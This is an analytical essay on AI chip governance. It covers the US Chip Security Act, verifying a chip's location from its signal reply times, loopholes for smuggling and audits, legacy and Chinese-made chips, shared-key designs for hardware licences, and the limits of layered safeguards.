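The main objection to Ansari's standard is that evidence may come too late. If inspectors visit every six months and a forbidden training run takes three, a state that breaks its seals just after one visit can finish the run three months before the next. Daily checks would leave time to respond to a long training run, but perhaps not to the theft of a finished model, which takes much less time to copy. And if the model could help cause a pandemic or escape human control, punishing the state afterwards would not undo the harm.

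Petrie and Aarne accept this limit. They recommend tamper evidence where inspectors have access to the chips and nobody has to stop misuse immediately. For an adversary willing to break the rules openly, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the attacker can use it. I think Ansari's standard is therefore sensible for slow violations by states that still care about their agreements. It is inadequate for a rule that must never be broken, and no one has yet shown that an AI chip can meet a higher standard against a state.

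## What happens when a law requires chips to report where they are?

Evidence that arrives late is more useful against smuggling than against a short, forbidden training run, because the buyer of a smuggled chip wants to use it for years. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up, as the policy researcher Tao Burga explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

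The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to fill this gap. It is the closest real example of a law requiring hardware protection, but lawmakers have loosened some of its requirements, and a company might be able to comply without changing its chips.

### The bill's path through Congress

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025, and the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later. The House bill offers exporters a possible benefit in return for complying, because the government might relax its controls and allow larger shipments to more countries if it could detect smuggling more easily.

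That same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's latest systems weighed almost two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Both statements matter because the bill's central term, "chip security mechanism", is broad enough to cover software, firmware, hardware or something physical. One draft submitted to the US House of Representatives listed periodic audits at the buyer's site and periodic certifications by an American company as examples. By contrast, an amendment that the US House of Representatives (2025) received in August 2025 would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification".

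In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill and approved the new version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Exported chips would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The August wording concerned a chip's location, while the March wording concerns whether someone has diverted it, which an audit can also establish.

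In July, lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to pass than a measure on its own. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that support grew further in November after news of a relationship between Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). China denies the spying allegation.

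Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote within days, but the measure is not yet law. The committee's March version gives the fullest description of how the tracking might work, though negotiators may have changed its details.

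### Locating a chip by its reply time

The leading technical method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends the signature back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the signature. No signal can travel faster than light, whose speed is *c*, and this one has to go there and back, so the distance *d* between the server and the key satisfies

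*d* ≤ *ct*/2.

Light travels about 300,000 km in a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the key within

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the key cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. With several servers, the key must lie where all their circles overlap, which can narrow its location considerably.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can seem farther from Singapore than it is, but never nearer. A satellite-navigation receiver is easier to fool, because someone can feed it imitation signals that make it report a false location. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank IAPS considers timed replies much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls.

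A slow reply does not prove that a chip is in China, because a chip in Malaysia on a congested network could reply just as slowly. Even a perfect fibre connection is slower than the formula allows, because light travels through glass at only about two thirds of its speed in empty space. In 10 milliseconds, a signal can travel at most about 1,000 km through cable and back, and signing the reply takes up some of that time. The regulator must still use the speed in empty space, since a cheater might use radio links. Honest owners therefore need a server fairly close by to pass the test.

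Repeating the test helps them, because a single fast reply is enough to clear a chip at that moment. Suppose network delays spoil 30% of an honest chip's replies. If the delays are independent, the chance that five replies in a row are all too slow is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

Among 100,000 honest chips, about 240 would still fail all five tests. The real number could be much higher, because a data centre with a poor connection may respond slowly in every test. Somebody would have to investigate each case, because a failed test isn't conclusive.

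The test also locates the key, which may not be in the same place as the parts of the chip that do the computing. An owner who extracted the key, as researchers have done with other processors, could leave it on a small computer in Singapore and send the chip to China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model. The fingerprint would also have to be part of the timed reply, or a computer in Singapore could answer in time while the chip sent its fingerprint more slowly from China.

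### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

They looked at inspections in person, by mail and by video, at inventory software, and at automatic ways to locate a chip using GPS, the networks it connects to, or timed replies. Only in-person inspections and timed replies met all four standards. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

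A video inspection would fall short, since smugglers have allegedly fooled inspectors in person with replica servers. Timed replies are harder to fake because copying a chip's serial number doesn't copy its private key. An inspector could also use that key by having the chips in the room sign a message, instead of just reading their labels.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more per dollar than timed replies, probably because one server can test thousands of chips repeatedly, while inspectors have to travel to each site. The simulations varied only the assumptions the researchers thought of, though, and the comparison could change if smugglers found a cheap way to extract keys. Feldgoise recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious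 results.

Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

Timed replies also have serious limits. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not an approved data centre from an unapproved one across town. The method also can't show who is using a chip. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critic of the bill gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

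That objection is sound, but it is a reason to add a further rule, not to drop location checks. The defence bill would add one by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. A location check could support such a rule by showing which chips are in data centres whose customer records the government can demand.

### What the bill leaves open

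Under the March version, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site could count as the security mechanism, partly because some data centres have no outside connection and so cannot answer a server's query. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by quoting its text in answer to several criticisms. Another CAIS Action Fund document presents the audit option as protection for these offline sites, but the March version doesn't limit audits to them.

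Rehman, who claims no legal training, points out that the text says "periodic" and not "random". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips for the day or bring in decoys, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Audits are also slow to detect losses. If an auditor comes once a year and a smuggler removes chips at a random time between visits, the loss goes unnoticed for six months on average. If the chips had to answer a server every day, their absence would be noticed by the next day.

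Supporters of the bill disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose what suits them, while Rehman reads it as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. Both could be right if the department sets a standard and lets companies decide how to meet it. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend roughly this, with their four criteria as the standard. If the department set a weaker standard, companies would have a financial reason to choose the cheapest method, which might be a signed letter. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the bill (CBO 2026) lists "legal attestations" among the possible mechanisms, along with audits and location trackers. These attestations are only formal statements by a company, unlike those that a chip signs with its own key.

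The May 2025 bill gave the department 180 days to require a basic mechanism, and the March version gives it a year. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved roughly 230,000 chips a year in 2024 and 2025, so a year's delay could matter a good deal.

Stronger protections would take longer, possibly until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. By then, chips on sale today would no longer be among the best for advanced work. The earlier bill also said the department "shall" require the stronger protections it found appropriate, while the March version says it "may". Rehman notes that these deadlines are maximums, so a determined department could act sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes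 several methods that the government could introduce in about a year. This suggests that the first deadline is realistic but the later ones are generous.

The March version also lets the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to. IAPS recommends combining timed replies with a central register of chips, and the system probably couldn't work well without one. A server can test only the chips it has a record of, and it needs that record to detect when a chip that should reply doesn't.

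Even if all of this worked, it would only detect a smuggled chip. According to a clause quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the Act must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The quoted words would still let a manufacturer add such a mechanism, although the group says that the Act forbids them. If no manufacturer did, a chip that reached China would keep computing at full speed, and its new owner could disconnect it from the server that checks its location.

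### Can companies do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff were more confident in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) traces this account to an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the account depends on the memory of one politician who wants the bill to pass.

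Nvidia's own actions are better evidence of whether chips can be tracked, and it can hardly maintain that tracking is impossible when it makes tracking a condition of sale. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they are in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, it said it would require the software for certain cloud companies outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

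But Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than smugglers are thought to have moved in a single year. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to customers who refuse. The software relies on signed reports, which only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support. The older H100s, which appear in several smuggling cases, can't produce them. A signature identifies the chip that sent a report, but locating the chip also requires timing its reply.

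The two sides may be using "feasible" in different senses. Adding a location check to a new Nvidia chip seems clearly feasible, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the methods for tracking chips mature. Confirming the location of every advanced chip that American companies export, including those that pass through several resellers, is a much larger task. Nobody has shown that any method could do it against an owner who can extract keys.

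The answer would matter legally because the March version requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. If companies persuaded the Commerce Department that timed replies were impractical, the department could accept audits instead. The companies know the most about what their chips can do, but they also have the most to gain from saying the chips can do little.

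Companies that sell location checks have the opposite interest. GeoComply and its partner ASF published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report in favour of the bill. It argues that smugglers depend on exporters being unable to compare a chip's stated destination with its real one. This fairly describes many known cases. But GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* refers readers to the joint report and advertises the company's own services for checking chip locations, so the law would bring the company customers. GeoComply's long experience with regulated businesses is less relevant than it sounds, because a chip's owner can open the machine and attack the hardware.

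The Chinese government has objected to the idea since it first surfaced. In summer 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives over American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20 chip, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

### From an alert to an arrest

Under the March version, people must follow up when a chip stops answering. The Commerce Department must write a rule under which BIS learns of any failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip's silence proves nothing by itself, but it does start an inquiry. The time for repairs also gives an exporter some room to treat a missing chip as a broken one, which it may prefer to do because reporting a loss could mean admitting that it sold to a smuggler.

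BIS then has to investigate, with resources that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as extremely constrained. The investigation may lead to a shell company that has already closed, or to a dealer in China beyond the reach of American courts.

A rough calculation shows where such a system is weakest. Suppose the location check flags 90% of diverted chips, exporters report 80% of those, BIS investigates 20% of the reports, and half of its investigations reach someone whom a court can punish. The share of diverted chips that leads to a punishment is

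0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7.2%.

Improving the location check so that it flags 99% of diverted chips raises the result only to 7.9%, while doubling the number of investigations raises it to 14.4%. These figures are invented, but if BIS is as short of resources as Transformer suggests, more investigators would help more than a better location check. A much better check could even make matters worse for a while if it produced more reports than BIS staff could read.

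Alerts can still help without a conviction, because the government can stop sales to a suspicious buyer much sooner than it can prosecute one. If a smuggler would otherwise ship the same number of chips every month for two years, an alert that leads to the shipments being stopped after three months keeps seven eighths of the chips from being smuggled. But someone at BIS has to act on the alert within those three months, and the smuggler may start again under another company's name.

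I think the measure's weakest point is therefore acting on a detection, not the physics of the location check. An operating licence would depend less on such action, since it can expire without anyone tracing the smuggler. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster intends to propose a law in the new year that would require such licences, although a chip that Washington can switch off may be hard to sell abroad.

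## Does hardware protection work if only some adopt it?

A rule built into hardware applies only to computing done on chips that carry it. If the US government withholds a licence, that has no effect on someone who buys chips that run without one. The rule applies to a Chinese company that rents licensed chips in Malaysia, but not to an American company that runs the same program on older chips in Texas. The share of the world's computing that the rule must cover depends on its aim.

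### How much coverage is enough?

The most demanding aim is to stop small-scale misuse, such as a criminal group running a downloaded model without its refusals, because a rule against it needs almost complete coverage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips from 2026 will have as much computing power as 23 million H100s. If governments later recovered or locked 99.99% of that, the rest would still equal 2,300 H100s, enough for 287 groups that needed eight each.

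Limiting the largest training runs requires less coverage. Suppose such a run needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100s working together for months. At 99% coverage, the equivalent of 230,000 H100s would remain uncontrolled, and a developer would have to collect almost half of them from their various owners. The rule can therefore work even if many scattered chips escape it, as long as it covers nearly all the large clusters. Covering only the leading developers' own clusters wouldn't be enough, because most of the world's AI computing power is elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

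Hardware protection requires the least adoption when two states want to prove to each other that they are keeping a promise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III: International Security Applications* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how each state could install flexHEG devices only in the data centres where it trains its most powerful models. The devices would sign statements about the jobs they ran. If those jobs accounted for nearly all of a site's capacity, little would be left for a secret training run there. Even with very few devices, a state could use them to run agreed safety tests on its finished models in a way the other state could verify.

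These statements don't cover chips a state hasn't declared, so other states have to find those by other means. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, from the clearing of the land in October 2023. It estimates when each building began operating from signs such as moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. But Huawei wasn't hiding the site, where work began after an official ceremony. A government that wanted to hide a data centre might convert an existing factory. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to monitor such factories, and to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes.

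Partial adoption works better for verifying a promise than for enforcing one. If only some data centres have chips that block forbidden work, a developer willing to break the rule openly can move the work to a data centre without them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think enforcement at selected sites usually adds little to verification.

Unlike a limit on training, hardware protection for a model's weights could benefit a company even if no other company adopted it. The chips could refuse to send the weights to any device without the same protection, which would make it harder for thieves to use the model elsewhere.

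### What happens to the old chips?

Even if every new chip carried the rule, legacy chips would remain. A simple example shows how their importance changes. Assume that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, that every new chip complies from a certain date, and that no chip wears out. After four years, the legacy share of the stock is

1 / 2⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 6%.

Assume also that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After four years, the legacy chips can achieve what would originally have taken

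3⁴ = 81

times as much computing. Their share has shrunk, but they can produce far more capable models than before.

The stock has recently grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. After four years, the legacy share would be 2.6% if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and 1.2% if it kept tripling. Ignoring worn-out chips makes little difference to the total because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

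How fast algorithms improve is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, which over four years would multiply the legacy chips' equivalent computing power by 16 to about 1,300. MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year would multiply it by about 13 million over the same period.

The cost of running a finished model has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI put the general fall at about 13-fold a year. These figures partly reflect cheaper new chips, so costs would fall less for someone using old ones.

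The starting date matters as much as these rates. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a rule that begins three years later leaves about 16 times as much legacy computing power (2.5³ ≈ 15.6). The legacy share four years after the start is 2.6% either way, so it does not reflect the effect of the delay. The amounts are already large, since Nvidia's 2026 output alone is enough for about 20 data centres the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

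Whether the share or the amount of computing power matters more depends on the threat. Aarne and Petrie emphasise the share. They argue that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the leaders should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. They conclude that rules need only cover the frontier as it advances. This argument is persuasive for a contest between states, where relative strength counts, but less so for biological weapons. A model that can help design a virus doesn't become safer when someone else has a better model, and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

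Governments could at least find most of the old chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by random inspections and, where possible, a recall to add flexHEG protections. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and their chips would be easy to list. Smuggled chips would be harder to list. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about eight times the current capacity of the Horinger site.

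### Gaming cards and downloaded models

Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips and may be better value. Aarne and Petrie would still exempt them, because they think too few exist for a large secret cluster and that anyone trying to buy a substantial fraction would attract attention. Criminals could use a handful of cards to run or fine-tune a model, but Aarne and Petrie argue that the criminals would probably lack a powerful model's weights, because flexHEG devices would protect them.

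If developers publish a model's weights, a chip rule that exempts ordinary computers can't stop someone from removing the model's refusals and using it at home. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Gomes points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

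Adding locks to new gaming cards would also leave a gap, because recalling the millions already sold would probably be impractical. Aarne and Petrie mention the milder option of a small tax on general-purpose designs or fast networking, so that most new consumer chips would resemble those in game consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. This would make stockpiling harder with little effect on people who only want to play games.

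Gomes also warns that strict controls can push people towards equipment that nobody monitors, and cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people get around inconvenient rules at work, but it is weak evidence about chips, since opening a forbidden website is much easier than obtaining an uncontrolled server.

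### Chips made in China

China makes its own AI chips, and an American chip rule would not apply to them. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That sounds small, but it may be enough to exceed the thresholds in current laws. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second. Suppose a developer used 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, and achieved 30% of the theoretical maximum. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take

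10²⁶ / (1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 4.2 million seconds,

or about 48 days. This assumes that all the buildings could work on one model, which might be difficult in practice.

Chinese companies already use Huawei's Ascend chips for serious work. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, says the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training is harder to move to new hardware than answering users' questions, but Meituan, another Chinese company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

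Outsiders have little information about how common this is. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform as of May 2026. Among notable developers, it found that only Zhipu AI disclosed using Ascend chips, though others may use them without saying so.

Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1% until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, the figure would be only about 11%.

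A rule on all chips outside China would therefore cover most of the world's new computing power, which is good coverage for preserving a lead. But 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill nearly eleven sites like Horinger, so the rule would need China's cooperation to stop everyone from training a certain kind of model.

### Is governing AI chips the same as governing all computers?

Developers no longer have to keep all their chips in one building to train a model. In older training methods, chips exchanged updates constantly, but newer methods let each site work alone for long periods. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

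As a rough calculation, suppose each site has to send a two-byte update for every parameter every 38 minutes. A model with 10 billion parameters would require about 70 megabits a second, which many office connections can provide. A model with a trillion parameters would require about 7 gigabits a second, which is manageable between data centres but not between homes. A home computer's graphics card also couldn't hold a model that large.

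Distributed training mainly helps people combine chips that have no meter, because licensed chips would still count their own work. The owner of several modest legacy clusters in different countries could train one model on all of them without building a site that satellites can easily spot. If volunteers or criminals trained a model this way, regulators might also have no central operator they could order to stop.

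The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI is "just distributed computing", and that governing it as a general capability would therefore require total control of the world's networked computers, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

For small-scale misuse, Mueller seems to be right. A gaming computer can run a useful model, and no plausible rule would cover every gaming computer. For the largest training runs, the argument depends on whether scattered machines can keep up with the best clusters. Ansari considers this unclear, but thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest runs. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train the most powerful models of the day on large numbers of home computers.

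### A few factories

The best reply to Mueller is that AI chips currently have their own supply chain, with very few companies in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three components. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors and joins them to their memory, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80–85% of TSMC's most important packaging capacity, and in late 2025 they took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory.

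The four designers use only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor manufacturing, because phones and personal computers use the same production lines. A rule on those lines would therefore affect computing in general, as Mueller argues. But almost all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging goes into AI chips, so a rule could target those two without affecting laptops. If the four designers added a licence check, or TSMC packaged only chips that had one, most new AI computing power would come from chips with the check.

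A government could make that decision quickly, but the engineering would take longer. In Ansari's timetable, rule-enforcing chips become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 at the earliest. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and thinks China probably won't have its own advanced chip-printing machines before then. The forecast doesn't cover how long the concentration will last after 2030, when the rule would depend on it most.

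The rule itself might shorten that period. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and others in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. A compulsory lock could also speed up that industry by giving buyers a reason to want chips without one.

For now, those buyers would pay about 3.4 times as much for the same amount of raw computing from Huawei as from Nvidia. That estimate uses Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. But the two chips cost about the same relative to how fast they move data, and that speed often limits how fast a model can write its answers. A company that mainly runs finished models might therefore switch to Huawei more readily than one that trains them, if Huawei could make enough chips.

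### Who holds the switch?

Buyers have a strong reason to refuse licensed chips, because in a dispute whoever signs the licences could switch off the chips that a country's hospitals, banks or army rely on.

In July 2025, China's government questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Within days, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit a kill switch, which he compared to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

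Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it wants to sell chips in China and elsewhere. The security argument still counts against a scheme with a single signing key, which a thief could steal, but it counts less against designs that divide the power to sign among several holders.

The episode also shows that suspicion alone can hurt sales. Nvidia said the H20 had no kill switch, but Chinese officials could not easily check. If the US government required one in future chips, China would know it was there.

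Countries other than China also object. Ansari reports that those without chip industries worry about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. A country with one or two data centres would have nothing to fall back on if its licences stopped, and no chip factories to use in retaliation.

### Can shared control make the switch acceptable?

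FlexHEG's designers offer three answers to these objections: open designs, approval by several governments, and limits on future rules that nobody can later remove.

Open designs let a buyer's experts look for hidden switches, but those experts can miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designs were public.

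One proposal is that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor and every device contain both. The device would act only when the two agreed, so neither bloc could secretly free its own chips from the restrictions. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it didn't expect them to collude. The extra processor might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the device's price. But since the device locks when the processors disagree, a bloc with a backdoor in its own processor could cause a disagreement on purpose to switch off the other bloc's chips.

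Open designs do nothing about a switch that everyone knows is there. For that, flexHEG relies on sharing the power to sign. Suppose *n* governments hold keys and a chip needs signatures from *k* of them to keep running. Any *k* governments can keep a rule-breaker's chips running, and any

*n* − *k* + 1

can shut down an innocent country's chips by refusing to sign. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier.

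If five governments must all sign a chip's operating licence, any one of them can shut down anybody's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that one signature from any major state would be enough, so a shutdown would require all of them to refuse. This gives buyers the most protection, but a smuggler or a secret project would then need only one friendly government. If three signatures are required, three governments would have to collude either to shut down a buyer's chips or to license illicit ones. However, if three of the five are close allies, they can do both, and dividing the keys protects nobody else.

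If states set the rules by majority vote, a majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. Giving every major state a veto would prevent this, but then a new restriction would pass only if even the government least worried about the danger agreed to it.

Vetoes create another problem because the rules in a flexHEG device expire so that owners have to install new versions. If the governments couldn't agree on a new version, every chip would lock. A state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips could veto new versions to disable everyone else's.

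Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of governments extend the existing rules when talks fail, which opens another way to cheat. If an extension needs only one signature, a state could publicly approve stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and use them in some of its data centres. If there are three governments and an extension needs two signatures, any two can threaten the third with a lockdown. One possible remedy is to keep each government's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

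Irreversible limits on future rules would help against a captured majority if anyone could write them. The most useful limit would forbid rules that disadvantage particular states, but no one knows how to define "disadvantage" precisely enough for a chip to check. For example, a ban on the largest training runs would apply to every country but mainly hurt those able to carry them out.

A guaranteed minimum is easier to define. Chips in small clusters with slow connections could always run anything, and models that had once been approved could stay approved forever. If hostile governments took over the scheme, a country could still run the models its hospitals already used, but it could not develop leading ones. Aarne and Petrie think major states would not accept that limit indefinitely. The minimum also weakens security, since a criminal group could use the same small clusters. Aarne and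 Petrie would set the permitted cluster size at about what criminals could obtain anyway.

None of these answers removes the central objection, because some group of governments always controls whether the chips work. States may therefore accept chips that report what they do long before they accept chips that can refuse to work. If an agreement relied only on reports, a government could stop reporting whenever it liked, and the others could then drop their own restraints. Aarne and Petrie think this would often be more stable than rules built into the chips, since a state that secretly broke the rules would gain a shorter lead before its rivals could respond.

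Such an agreement would still be vulnerable to chips that go missing. Suppose a country has a million protected chips and normally loses track of 1% of them a year through breakdowns, thefts and bad records. Its government could move several thousand to a secret site and report them as lost, and other governments couldn't easily prove otherwise. An operating licence would stop those chips from working, but without one the other governments would have to find them.

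## How much does combining the layers add?

Inspectors and intelligence agencies have to find chips that a government has falsely reported lost, so hardware protection depends on people and institutions outside the chip. Law and software also depend on hardware and on each other. Only the law can require meters on every manufacturer's chips and punish owners who disable them, but courts need evidence, and a signed count from a chip is better evidence than a developer's own figures. Judging the content of a model's answers still takes software such as classifiers.

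Ansari and Gomes both favour combining several kinds of protection. Gomes compares five threats from open-weight models with the hardware, software, institutions and liability rules that might counter them, and finds that no single kind is enough. For example, software does nothing to stop sanctions evasion. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about misuse by people who aren't running a business.

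An extra protection can cover a threat that the others miss, or it can act as a backup against the same threat. The benefit of a backup depends on whether the protections fail independently.

### When failures multiply

Suppose that a chip's licence check, a data centre's scheduling software and a regulator's inspections would each miss an unapproved training run one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

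0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten independent protections of this quality would all fail only once in ten billion times. But if the same conditions defeat every one of them, the chance of failure is still one in ten, and the other nine protections add nothing.

In engineering, a common-cause failure is an event that defeats several protections at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner with three hydraulic lines, any of which could back up the others. An accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that contained all three.

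If there is a 5% chance of an event that defeats all three layers, the total chance of failure is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times the figure for independent failures. A fourth layer as good as the others would lower it only to 5.01%, because the shared event would defeat that layer too. Halving the chance of the shared event would lower the total to 2.6%.

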